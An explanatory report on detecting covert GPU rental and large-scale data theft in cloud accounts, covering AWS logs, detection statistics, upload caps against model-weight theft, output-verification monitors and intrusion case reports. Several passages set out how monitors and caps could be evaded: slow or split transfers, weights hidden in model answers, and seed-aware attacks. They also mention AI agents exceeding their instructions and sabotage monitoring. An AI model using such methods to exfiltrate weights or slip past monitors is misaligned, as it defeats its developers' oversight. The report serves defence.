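# Cloud and network signs of covert GPU use and large-scale data theft

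## How GPU rental, cloud credentials and traffic records work

Companies that build or use AI models rent much of their computing power by the hour from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. They usually rent GPU instances, which are virtual machines with graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. Anyone with a working login to a company's cloud account may be able to start GPU instances at the company's expense and copy out any data the login can access. Covert compute procurement is renting, launching or diverting computing power without the knowledge or permission of whoever owns or pays for it. Exfiltration is moving data without authorization out of the systems that should hold it.

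Covert GPU use and large-scale data theft both leave traces in the cloud provider's records, but legitimate work leaves nearly the same traces. For example, eight GPU instances might start in a company's account at 2 a.m., and at 6 a.m. one of them might send 140 gigabytes of encrypted data to an address outside the company. The cause could be a thief with a stolen password, or an engineer whose training job waited in a queue for cheap capacity until early morning and then delivered the finished model to a customer.

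Four signals bear on a case like this, and each has an innocent reading:

- Unexpected GPU launches, meaning machines of a kind, at an hour or in a place that is unusual for the account. Research teams change their plans often and take GPUs when they can get them.
- Use of short-lived credentials, login tokens that expire by themselves, usually within minutes or hours. Thieves use them, and so does almost every well-run system.
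- Large encrypted uploads to unfamiliar destinations. Every new customer, supplier or backup service is unfamiliar once.
- Sustained outbound transfers from systems holding sensitive data. Backups and copies between offices also run for hours, often from exactly those systems.

A look-alike is legitimate activity that produces the same signal as an attack. To tell look-alikes from attacks, a detector usually compares new activity with a baseline, a statistical description of what is normal for one user, machine or destination. Its recall is the share of attacks it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks. If a detector finds nine of the ten thefts in a year but raises 900 alarms, its recall is 90 per cent. Its precision is only 1 per cent, and with so many false alarms, the people on duty will probably have stopped reading them.

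### From an account to a running machine

The customer opens an account, which receives the bill. Inside it, administrators create principals, which are users, roles and services that the provider can identify and give permissions to. A role belongs to no one person; people and programs take it on temporarily. In *Security best practices in IAM*, its guide to managing identities and permissions, AWS tells customers to grant each principal only the permissions its task requires. A principal with the right permission starts machines by sending a command that specifies their type, number and region (a geographical group of data centres). On EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, this command is RunInstances. Datadog Security Labs, in *Launching EC2 instances*, points defenders to the log entry of that name.

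Even an account with permission to launch GPU machines is limited by quotas, which cap how much of a resource it may run. A launch that would exceed the account's quota in a region fails, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*. AWS counts GPU machines by their virtual processor cores, or vCPUs. In the worked examples of AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*, a small GPU machine uses 4 vCPUs, so a quota of 8 allows two of them, while a single p6-b200.48xlarge, a machine for heavy AI work, needs 192. Customers must request a quota increase separately for each region. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* describes a quota for each GPU model in each region and a further limit on the total across all regions.

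AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* lists a default quota of zero for both of AWS's main GPU families when the machines are rented from spare capacity. An account that has never used GPUs this way therefore needs a higher quota first, and the request for one is a useful sign because it comes before the expense. An AI company gets no such warning, because its researchers raised the quotas long ago and a thief who enters the account can use the unused quota.

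The price depends on how the customer buys. An on-demand instance starts at once if a machine is free and runs until the customer stops it. A spot instance uses spare capacity at a discount of up to 90 per cent, but AWS can take it back with two minutes' notice. A reservation guarantees machines for a fixed period. AWS lets customers book blocks of one to 64 GPU instances up to eight weeks ahead (AWS, 2026). *Secure short-term GPU capacity for ML workloads with EC2 Capacity Blocks* lists a p5.48xlarge, which has eight high-end GPUs, at $55.04 an hour on demand and $34.61 reserved. If the eight machines in the example were this type, they would have cost about $1,760 on demand by six o'clock.

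Because GPUs are scarce, legitimate customers may launch them in unusual regions or at unusual hours. AWS advises customers whose launches fail to try another region, try again in off-hours, or add spot instances. Datadog Security Labs tells defenders to look for instances in regions the company does not use and for sizes unusual in the organisation, especially GPU machines. Both recommendations are sound, but an engineer who follows AWS's advice and moves to a new region will trigger an alert built on Datadog's. Spot requests also make launch times less informative. According to AWS's *Spot Instances*, an unfilled request retries automatically until capacity appears, and a persistent request goes back into the queue after an interruption. A spot instance may therefore launch at two in the morning only because other customers' demand has fallen overnight.

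### Keys and short-lived credentials

A program that sends commands to the cloud must prove which principal it acts for. The older method is an access key, a secret that works until somebody disables it. If a developer leaves one in a shared file, anyone who finds it a year later can still use it. A short-lived credential limits that damage. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* gives lifetimes of a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS rejects the credential.

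Expiry gives less protection against an intruder who is already inside. The holder of a temporary credential can request a new one before the old one expires, provided the principal still has permission, and a credential issued in one region works in all of them. AWS also supplies temporary credentials to its rented machines, where any application can use them, whether or not it belongs to the owner.

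AWS recommends that customers require temporary credentials for both people and workloads. It accepts long-lived keys only where temporary credentials are impractical, such as for WordPress plugins and outside tools that cannot take on a role. It also recommends temporary credentials for the automated pipelines that build and test software, which can obtain one for each run through a trust relationship. In an account that follows these recommendations, nearly every command carries a short-lived credential, so the presence of one is almost useless as evidence. It is more useful to check which role issued the credential, what network address it came from, and whether the commands resemble what that role usually does. A long-lived key in active use may well be more unusual than a temporary credential.

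### What the records hold and when they arrive

An API log is the provider's record of commands given to an account. AWS's log, CloudTrail, records who made each request, the service and action requested, the parameters, and the response. Entries typically arrive within five minutes. A customer reported longer waits in *Why does CloudTrail take 10-15 minutes to log IAM user ConsoleLogin failures*, and the accepted answer cited AWS's caveat that five minutes is an average and isn't guaranteed.

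AWS CloudTrail's default settings leave two gaps. First, customers can look back over 90 days of commands, but only for one region at a time, so an administrator looking at the home region will not see machines launched on another continent. Customers can close this gap by configuring a log that covers all regions. Second, the default settings don't record operations on individual stored files. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* classes these as data events, separate from management events such as changing permissions or network settings. CloudTrail logs management events by default, but customers must switch on logging for data events and pay extra for it. With the default settings, an investigator would find a record of the GPU machine's launch, but none of the stored file being read before the machine sent it away.

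A flow log is a traffic record that shows who exchanged how many bytes with whom and when, but not the content. AWS's *Flow log records* lists fields for the source and destination addresses, ports, packet and byte counts, and start and end times. AWS groups traffic into windows of up to ten minutes, or one minute on its newer hardware, then takes roughly another five to ten minutes to deliver the record. The first sign of a large upload can therefore come some 20 minutes after it began. When traffic passes through a gateway, the ordinary destination field may hold the gateway's address, and the default format omits the field for the final destination.

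DNS turns a name such as example.com into a numeric address, so DNS logs help defenders match addresses to names. According to AWS's *Resolver query logging* (2025), each entry includes the name requested, the machine that sent the query, the time and the answer. The resolver doesn't log repeated queries that it can answer from its cache, so a defender can learn from the log that a machine looked up a storage service, but not how often the machine connected to it.

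None of these records shows what happens inside the machine. To see that, the owner needs a host sensor, a small program on the instance that observes running processes. AWS recommends such sensors alongside the other logs in its advice on unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. It also lists warning signs, such as unfamiliar processes, traffic to unfamiliar addresses, and sustained GPU use that does not fit normal business. How quickly sensors report varies by product, but coverage is the greater worry because a machine launched by a thief may have no sensor.

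Billing data arrives last. AWS's detector of unusual spending runs about three times a day on figures that can be 24 hours old, and AWS says it needs ten days of history for a service new to the account before it can detect anything. AWS updates the detailed cost report at least once a day until the charges are final. The figures can also be wrong. Cloudability's *AWS - Incorrect Cost and Usage Report* (2026) records an incident in July 2026 in which AWS had to correct cost data for affected accounts. The bill still matters because organisations often discover unauthorised mining only after they notice the expense.

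### What encryption hides

Encryption hides the content of a transfer from anyone watching the network, but not its destination, timing or volume. It doesn't affect flow logs, which never contain the content, but it does hinder tools that inspect the data itself for customer records or secret files. Encrypted traffic isn't suspicious, since AWS recommends encryption for all data in transit. An unencrypted upload of 140 gigabytes would be more unusual than an encrypted one.

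The amount of data transferred isn't enough to identify what was in it. The 140 gigabytes might be video, a customer database or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which anyone with the file can run). The destination may not identify the recipient either. When traffic goes to AWS's own storage service, a flow log can include the service's name but has no field for the customer who owns the storage, so uploads to the company's own archive and to a thief's can look identical in the log.

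### The normal shape of machine-learning work

A training job launches many machines at once because they have to work together. The machines download a dataset, which is often very large and sometimes comes from a public source outside the company. During training they exchange intermediate results many times a minute. This creates an enormous amount of traffic, nearly all of it inside the private network. Egress, which is traffic that leaves a system, account or organisation, may be close to zero. A detector that counts bytes without separating internal traffic from egress will flag every large training run.

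At intervals the job writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, so that a failure doesn't erase the work already done. Checkpoints can be far larger than the finished model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A full checkpoint also includes extra numbers that a common training method keeps for each parameter, which brings it to around 14 bytes per parameter, or close to a terabyte. The job may write many checkpoints, in sudden bursts separated by quiet stretches. When training ends, somebody uploads the weights to wherever the model will run, and the machines are shut down.

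Other uses are shorter and less regular. AWS markets its reservations for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), quick prototypes and surges in user demand, and its guidance on short-term capacity also lists load tests and workshops. AWS recommends spot instances for jobs that can save a checkpoint and restart, so one legitimate job may launch machines several times in a night and read a huge file after each launch. According to the same guidance, customers keep GPU instances running longer than they need them for fear of not getting them back, which looks like neglect or worse.

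### Thieves, insiders and AI agents

An outside thief who obtains a credential still does not know which regions the company uses, how much quota is left or when its engineers work, and has to find out by trying. This tends to leave failed commands, logins from new addresses and machines in unusual regions. The warning signs from AWS and Datadog Security Labs fit this kind of thief best.

An insider starts with valid credentials, a reason to access the data and a good idea of what normal activity looks like. The login may not be unusual, and the baseline already includes the insider's own past activity. An employee who diverts GPUs the company already rents doesn't launch a new machine, so the API log has no launch to record and the bill may not change. The remaining evidence is the process running on the machine, or the destination and size of a transfer, and none of the logs record the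 employee's purpose.

An AI agent, a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions such as running commands, starts with whatever access its operator gave it for a task. It can go outside its instructions without stealing credentials or exceeding its permissions, and the cloud provider checks only permissions. If the agent runs under a developer's role, the log records its commands under that role, along with the developer's own. For more detail, customers can now have AWS log activity in the web browsers and code interpreters it hosts for agents. These are data events, which AWS logs only if the customer turns them on.

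## What arithmetic shows about transfer times, upload limits and false alarms

### How long a theft takes

The time it takes to copy a file out of a data centre is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. Engineers usually give file sizes in bytes and connection speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second

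A one-terabyte (1 TB) file, roughly the size of a large model's weights, contains 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, sending it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The table gives the times at slower rates and for the 140-gigabyte upload in the opening example.

| Rate | Sent per hour | Time for 140 GB | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 4,500 GB | 2 minutes | 13 minutes |
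| 100 Mbit/s | 45 GB | 3 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 4.5 GB | 31 hours | 9 days |

At the fastest of these rates, an alarm based on flow logs can't stop the theft, because the whole file can be transferred before the first record arrives. At the slowest, 10 megabits per second, defenders have nine days, but the transfer uses only about as much bandwidth as two high-definition video streams, so nobody will notice it by glancing at a traffic graph.

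Compression shortens all of these times. A thief can tolerate slower and more awkward decompression than a company running the model for customers, so may shrink the weights by a factor of 16 or more. At 10 megabits per second, a factor of 16 cuts the transfer from nine days to 14 hours.

### Adding up slow transfers

Suppose a security team sets an alarm for any machine that sends out more than 50 GB in an hour. The alarm will go off for the 13-minute theft, but too late to matter, and it will miss both of the slower ones. A 4 GB threshold would catch those two, but it would also flag many backups and software releases, and a patient thief could avoid it by sending data even more slowly. The underlying problem is that the count restarts every hour, so with the 50 GB threshold, a machine that sends 49 GB every hour can send a terabyte in under a day without setting off the alarm.

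A cumulative sum carries the excess forward instead. For each destination the detector keeps a running total S, which it updates every hour:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of gigabytes sent to that destination in hour t, and k is an hourly allowance set a little above what the destination normally receives. The total S never falls below zero, so a quiet month doesn't offset a later theft. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level, h.

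For an unfamiliar destination, the team might set k at 0.5 GB and h at 100 GB. A theft at 10 megabits per second then adds 4 GB to the total every hour and sets off the alarm after 25 hours, when 112 GB has left, or about 11 per cent of the 1 TB model. At 100 megabits per second, the alarm goes off in the third hour. A steady transfer at r gigabytes an hour takes about h ÷ (r − k) hours to detect. A transfer at or below k is never detected, but sending 1 TB at 0.5 GB an hour takes 83 days.

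Legitimate transfers can also trigger the alarm. If an engineer delivers a 60 GB model to a new customer, the total rises to 59.5 and then falls by half a gigabyte an hour, so a second delivery the next day will set off the alarm. A thief can also split the data among several destinations, each with its own allowance. Using ten destinations shortens the 83 days to eight. The team therefore also needs a total for each machine or data store that sends the traffic, and probably one for the whole organisation.

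### Putting a cap on uploads

All of this gives defenders time only if the thief chooses to go slowly, whereas an upload limit forces the thief to. If the network physically cannot carry more than 100 GB a day out of a data centre, nobody can steal data through it any faster than that, however many of the machines inside they control. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the basic argument for limiting egress, and adds that text is usually much easier to compress than weights.

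Upload limits suit AI models better than most secrets, because model weights are enormous and the text a model writes for its customers is small, whereas stolen emails or source code may fit on a memory stick. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) estimated how much text a model would generate. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word. Greenblatt argued that a company wouldn't generate vastly more text with its best model than it had used to train it, since at that point it would do better to spend the money on training a better one. The number of tokens a model generates over its life might therefore be of the same order as its number of parameters, though Greenblatt called this ratio the main uncertainty in the proposal.

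His example was a future model that he called GPT-6, whose weights he assumed would take up 100 TB. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. In an experiment for the same post, Fabien Roger used a small model to help compress a larger one's answers and got below one bit per token, but a tenth of a bit looked unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, as much as the weights.

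Greenblatt gave about a 25 per cent chance that such a scheme could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and about a 60 per cent chance that compressing and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without strong guarantees. He said that he was not a security expert and had spent about four hours on the post.

Greenblatt's forecast of output has held up better than his forecast of model size. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Roy Rinberg estimates very roughly that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day, or about 90 trillion tokens in six months, compared with the 200 trillion Greenblatt projected from OpenAI's published usage. But Rinberg puts the size of a leading model at about 1 TB, a hundredth of what Greenblatt assumed. By these estimates, OpenAI sends out about as much data in text each day as a leading model contains.

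To see how long a cap delays a theft, let W be the size of the weights after any compression, C the daily cap, L the legitimate traffic per day, and f the share of that traffic that the thief can replace with stolen data:

days needed = W ÷ (C − L + f × L)

The term C − L is spare capacity. The cap must leave some, because demand has peaks and customers will not accept answers that stall. With a 1 TB model, 1 TB of legitimate traffic a day and a cap of 1.5 TB a day, a thief who takes over the entire connection (f = 1) needs 16 hours. A thief who uses only the spare capacity needs two days. Taking over the connection makes every customer's request fail, so somebody is bound to notice.

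If the company compresses legitimate text to a tenth of its size, it can lower the cap to 0.15 TB, and the first theft then takes about a week and the second about 20 days. That much compression is realistic. Rinberg and his co-authors used language models to compress real chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of their original size, and to 9 per cent after adapting the models to particular subjects. They also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the protected area attempts a problem and then asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, each answered with one bit. Rinberg calculates that stealing a 1 TB model would take 250 days if this always worked. In tests, the method closed between 23 and 72 per cent of the performance gap between the two models on easier problems and between 7 and 38 per cent on harder ones, and Rinberg says it isn't ready for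 use.

False alarms are also less of a burden under a cap, because a company can let suspicious output through and count it without investigating each flag. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed screening outgoing text for passages to which a language model assigns low probability. Such a filter will flag plenty of innocent text. But if the company lets out at most 100 megabytes of flagged text each day, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 20,000 days to remove 2 TB.

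Growing output is a more serious objection to upload limits than spare capacity. A commenter on Rinberg's post put current output at 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day and the weights of a leading model at 1 to 10 TB. Both numbers can grow, so protection depends on the ratio between them, which is worst for a small, cheap model with heavy use. Greenblatt acknowledged that his scheme would protect such models less well. Upload limits also do little to protect small secrets, such as passwords and most customer databases. In Rinberg's example, an office that sends out 1 GB a day holds a private 100-megabyte add-on to a public model, and a cap at that level would delay its theft by only 2.4 hours.

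A thief can also spread the theft over many machines. If 10,000 servers each send one ten-thousandth of a 1 TB model, each sends 100 megabytes, and no limit or running total on a single server will register anything odd. A cap on the data centre's shared exit will, because it applies to the combined traffic. But if a company keeps copies of the weights in ten data centres, a thief inside all of them can take a different tenth from each. The company then has to set caps that are low enough in total or add up the traffic across all ten.

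Greenblatt listed two further gaps that no upload cap can close. Attackers who control the data centre can run the model there for their own purposes without copying it, which is covert compute procurement. They can also carry storage devices out of the building.

### Anthropic's limits in service

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced upload limits in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new controls, which numbered over a hundred. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal weights before being detected, so they were presumably not that low yet. To set the limits, staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, and Anthropic says this had already improved its detection and response. The company also saw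 the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, should that become necessary.

The limits were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic published a risk report that described its weights as multi-terabyte files. Under that report, the security programme's scope excluded nation-state attackers with novel methods and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. According to a security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's second risk report, published that August, again listed egress limits among ten controls, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without revealing which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the egress limits have a known weakness. Anthropic also didn't give the size of the limit in its 2025 report or its February one, so nobody outside can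 put it into the formula above.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the main training run of the company's next model, partly to improve the security of its weights (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He also said he was willing to wait longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

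### Checking the text that has to leave

A company that sells access to a model has to send its customers answers, however low the upload cap, and a thief who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in the wording of those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce f, the share of this traffic that a thief can use to carry weights.

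A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token and picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Another computer with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick almost exactly the same tokens. In the proposed system, the company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample of the answers. If a thief has changed the wording to carry data, the answer will contain tokens that the trusted server would not have picked. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can process the finished text in a single pass.

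The match is never perfect, since GPUs round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could have come out differently on an honest server. The thief has to hide the data within this variation. If the checker would accept n different tokens at some position, the choice among them carries at most log₂ n bits, which is zero when n is 1 and one bit when n is 2.

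Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts. With the largest, less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the output remained usable for theft, which slows a thief more than 200-fold. Stealing a 1 TB model would then take over 200 days instead of about one day's traffic. The false-positive rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as below 1 per cent in the abstract and as 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions. In a 500-token answer, a rate of 1 per cent per token would mean five false flags, while 0.01 per cent would mean one false flag in every 20 answers.

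The guarantee holds only if the checking server and the logs are trustworthy, the thief can't predict which answers the server will check, and data has no other way out, such as the timing of messages. Answers that don't correspond to a real request must also be blocked, so that the thief can't use the spare capacity under the cap.

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to turn flags on single tokens into an alarm, because a defender doesn't know in advance whether a theft will run through one customer, many customers or one GPU. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, answer part of this with a close relative of the cumulative sum. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by

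1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a weight that the monitor sets from earlier answers. It keeps seven such scores, for mismatches of increasing severity, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. With these settings, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs, so long as the traffic and the software stay as they were when the team measured q.

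When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams of answers for each of four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It never raised one on honest traffic. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm at the first token the 2025 scheme classed as dangerous, missed this attack every time and raised an alarm on every honest stream.

An attacker who knew the seed and imitated ordinary rounding differences did better. On one model, the monitor missed this attacker completely over 250 answers while it leaked 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking 1 TB of weights would take well over a year, based on Rinberg's estimate of OpenAI's output. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers.

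### Rare attacks and many false alarms

A 1 per cent limit on false alarms over a monitor's whole life is unusual. Most detectors have a false-positive rate for each event they examine. When there are many events and few attacks, most alarms will be false even if that rate is low.

Take an organisation with 10,000 GPU launches, of which 2 are unauthorised. Its detector has a recall of 95 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate launches. On average it will flag 1.9 of the 2 unauthorised launches and 100 of the 9,998 legitimate ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the precision:

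precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

At a base rate of 0.0002, one launch in 5,000 is unauthorised, and the detector's precision is 1.9 per cent, meaning that about one alarm in 54 is real. Catching every unauthorised launch would raise precision only to 2 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than one legitimate launch in about 5,300.

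These inputs are illustrative, and the base rate matters most. If a law firm that never trains models had 20 GPU launches in a year, 2 of them by a thief, the same detector would have a precision of 91 per cent. Looking out for unexpected GPU machines is therefore excellent advice for the law firm but, on its own, close to useless for an AI company.

Anthropic's February 2026 report describes a real case of the same problem, from the monitoring of AI agents that write code for its staff. An AI model that checked a sample of the agents' actions had a recall of 91 per cent on 187 artificial examples with subtle attacks. In service it flagged around 10,000 items a week. A second model removed the common kinds of false alarm, software summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Neither the monitor nor the employees found any action that would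 contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage the report examines, so by that standard all the flagged items were false alarms.

### Combining signals

A second signal can help a great deal, depending on how the team combines it with the first. Suppose that within a day of launch, 80 per cent of unauthorised machines send a large upload to an unfamiliar destination, and 2 per cent of legitimate machines do the same. If the team raises an alarm when either signal appears, it will catch almost every attack but triple its false alarms to about 300. If it requires both, and the signals are independent, it keeps 1.5 of the 1.9 real alarms and only 2 of the 100 false ones. Precision rises from 1.9 to 43 per cent, while recall falls from 95 to 76 per cent.

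Odds are easier to work with when there are more than two signals. The odds that a launch is unauthorised start at 2 to 9,998. For each signal that appears, the team multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal appears in attacks divided by how often it appears in legitimate work. The ratio is 95 ÷ 1, or 95, for the launch detector and 80 ÷ 2, or 40, for the upload. Multiplying 2 ÷ 9,998 by 95 and then by 40 gives odds of 0.76 to 1, which is the same 43 per cent probability.

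Multiplying like this is correct only if the signals are independent both among attacks and among legitimate launches. In machine-learning work they usually aren't, because a new project with a new customer tends to bring an unusual machine type, an unfamiliar region and an unfamiliar destination in the same week. Only 2 per cent of all legitimate launches lead to such an upload, but the share might be 30 per cent among the 100 that the launch detector has already flagged. Requiring both signals would then leave 30 false alarms and a precision of about 5 per cent.

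The correct ratio for the second signal is the one measured among launches that already show the first. Here it is 80 ÷ 30, or 2.7. A team that measured each signal separately would have used 40 and believed its alarms were nine times as reliable as they were. A large GPU bill is a more extreme case. It looks alarming and is rare across all accounts, but every large GPU launch produces one, whoever ordered it, so the bill's ratio is close to 1 once the team knows about the launch.

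## Case reports of GPUs rented with stolen credentials or false accounts

Case reports cannot provide the rates needed for such a calculation, because they describe attacks that somebody noticed and leave out the legitimate launches around them. But they show which traces thieves leave and in what order, and some of those traces appear before the theft has cost any money.

### A mining campaign, step by step

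In a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, an intruder used stolen logins to mine cryptocurrency in several AWS customers' accounts. Mining means running calculations that earn digital coins, and using other people's accounts makes it more profitable because the miner doesn't pay for the machines. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign*, the intruder used valid logins with almost full administrator rights and did not exploit a flaw in AWS.

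The first trace was that the commands came from an outside hosting company, in a network and location unusual for the accounts. The intruder then asked AWS for the accounts' EC2 quotas, to find out how many machines each could run. Next, the intruder made several trial launches using EC2's "DryRun" flag, which makes AWS check whether the customer has permission to launch a machine without starting one. Finally, the intruder created two roles, one for AWS's automatic scaling service and one for Lambda, a service that runs small programs without a rented machine.

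Up to this point the victims had incurred no extra charges. Legitimate work can also leave each of the four traces. Engineers looking for GPUs routinely check quotas, deployment tools make trial launches, and most new projects need new roles. AWS suggests an alert on trial launches only for organisations that don't normally make them. Seeing all four traces within a few minutes is much more suspicious than seeing one, but an engineer setting up a new project from a hotel could also produce all four.

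The intruder first ran up charges with containers, packaged programs that AWS can run without the customer choosing a machine. The intruder created dozens of container clusters, and more than 50 in some attacks. In AWS's example, the intruder requested ten copies of a mining program, each with 16 vCPUs.

The intruder also set up 14 auto scaling groups, which keep a set number of machines running. Each group was to start with 20 machines and could grow to 999, for a total of 280 at the start and almost 14,000 at the limit. Some groups requested spot instances with GPUs or other machine-learning chips, and the rest requested ordinary on-demand machines. Once the groups had reached their quotas, the intruder launched more machines directly to use up any remaining quota. AWS doesn't report how many GPU machines started, which would have depended on each account's spot quota.

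The intruder then switched on termination protection, an AWS setting that blocks commands to delete a machine. An owner might use it to guard an important database server, but has less reason to use it on every machine in a large batch that started minutes ago. A script that automatically deletes suspicious machines will fail until somebody turns the protection off. Deleting the machines one at a time doesn't help much either, because an auto scaling group will replace them.

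The last trace was network traffic to mining pools, services that divide the work among many miners. Training a model doesn't require contacting one, so this signal is probably the campaign's hardest to confuse with legitimate use. But it appears only if the thief is mining, and only after the charges have started.

Miners were running within 10 minutes of the intruder's first access. CloudTrail records events with a delay, so even an alarm on the first command would leave only a few minutes before charges began, too little time for a person to wake up and log in. An automatic response could act in time, but it would also lock out any engineer who looked up a quota, and few teams will want that. Because mining charges accumulate by the hour, a team that responds after half an hour can still prevent nearly all the cost of an operation that would have run for weeks, though a response that late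 would not stop a file from being stolen.

Stopping the machines wouldn't have ended the intrusion, because the intruder had also created a Lambda function that anyone on the internet could call, and a new user with full rights over the account's email service, apparently for sending fraudulent messages.

AWS sells GuardDuty, the service whose alarms revealed the campaign, and has not published the number of victims or their losses. Its report is good evidence of what the intruder did but weak evidence of how often GuardDuty detects such intrusions.

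### A GPU machine set up for model training

On 28 November 2025 an intruder entered another AWS account, stayed for just under two hours and launched one GPU machine. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstructed the intrusion from the account's CloudTrail records. They work for Sysdig, which sells cloud detection tools, and their report recommends several rules from Sysdig's products. Outsiders can't check the reconstruction because the victim is unnamed.

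The intruder found a working access key in storage that the victim had left open to the public. The intruder had been searching for storage with names typical of AI tools, and this storage had such a name and held reference documents for AI models. The key belonged to a user who could read much of the account and change the code of Lambda functions. The intruder rewrote a function that ran with administrator rights so that it created a new key for an existing administrator, and had that key about eight minutes after finding the first. By minute 11 the account had another administrator, named "backdoor-admin".

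Brucato and Clark count 19 principals in the attack, made up of five users and 14 sessions of six roles. Counting each role once gives 11. A team that investigated one identity at a time would have seen only a small part of the attack.

The GPU launch came an hour and 42 minutes after the intrusion began. The intruder tried five times to launch a p5.48xlarge, but AWS had none available. The intruder then launched an older p4d.24xlarge, at $32.77 an hour, and shut it down five minutes later for unknown reasons.

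At that price the GPU machine cost the victim about $2.73, too little to trigger a billing alarm, though it would have cost about $23,600 a month if it had kept running. Quotas gave no warning either. A p4d.24xlarge needs 96 vCPUs, and the account must already have had room for them because the launch succeeded. Even the failed attempts looked ordinary, because engineers who need scarce GPUs also try several times and then settle for a smaller machine.

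The intruder had stored a setup script for a machine of this type in the victim's storage. The script would have installed Nvidia's GPU software and PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training models, then downloaded a checkpoint and started training a model on eight GPUs. It contained no mining program or mining pool address, so alarms designed to recognise mining would not have detected it. A host sensor would have reported the same processes as on a researcher's machine.

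The script could not have started any training as written, because it relied on a code repository that doesn't exist. Brucato and Clark could not determine whether the intruder wanted to train a model or resell the computing power. They took the nonexistent repository and the attempts to enter accounts numbered 123456789012 and 210987654321 as signs that an AI model had written much of the code. That seems likely, though a careless person could have typed the account numbers.

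The script had one feature that a security team could act on. It would have started a notebook server, a program for running code through a web browser, and opened it to the whole internet. The intruder had also created a firewall rule that admitted traffic from any address on every port. Together, these could have let the intruder keep using the machine after the victim cancelled every stolen key. Some researchers expose notebooks this way for convenience, but that is also a bad idea, so an alarm for it is useful even when it doesn't find an intruder.

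The GPU launch was among the weakest signs in the case. The failed attempts to take on administrator roles came at minute 6, the rewritten function at minute 8 and the new administrator at minute 11. A team that responded when the new administrator appeared would have had an hour and a half before the GPU started.

AWS said its services had "operated as designed" and blamed the misconfigured storage, according to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*. In the same statement, also in Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes*, AWS advised customers never to open storage to the public and to switch on monitoring services such as GuardDuty. Neither AWS nor Sysdig disputes that the victim left the key publicly accessible. The statement includes no advice on recognising an unauthorised training job.

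### When a short-lived credential is a warning sign

The intruders in both cases got in with ordinary users' credentials, and in the Sysdig case the credential was certainly a long-lived key. They used short-lived credentials afterwards. AWS issues one whenever somebody assumes a role, so each of the 14 role sessions in the Sysdig case used one. Legitimate programs also use short-lived credentials, so the useful evidence is how a principal uses them.

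The clearest sign is the use of a machine's credential from somewhere other than that machine. Incident responders at AWS describe an example from 22 September 2025. An outsider exploited a flaw in a web application to obtain the temporary credential that AWS had issued to the machine running the application. AWS records such a session under the machine's identification number, so the log showed which machine the credential belonged to.

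At 15:53 somebody used it from a Windows command line to try to create a user called "adm1n", and AWS refused. Six minutes later the same session signed in to AWS's website through Chrome. At 17:20 it listed the AI models available in a different region, and five minutes later it sent one of them a prompt. The prompt and answer totaled 1,070 tokens, far too few to notice on a bill.

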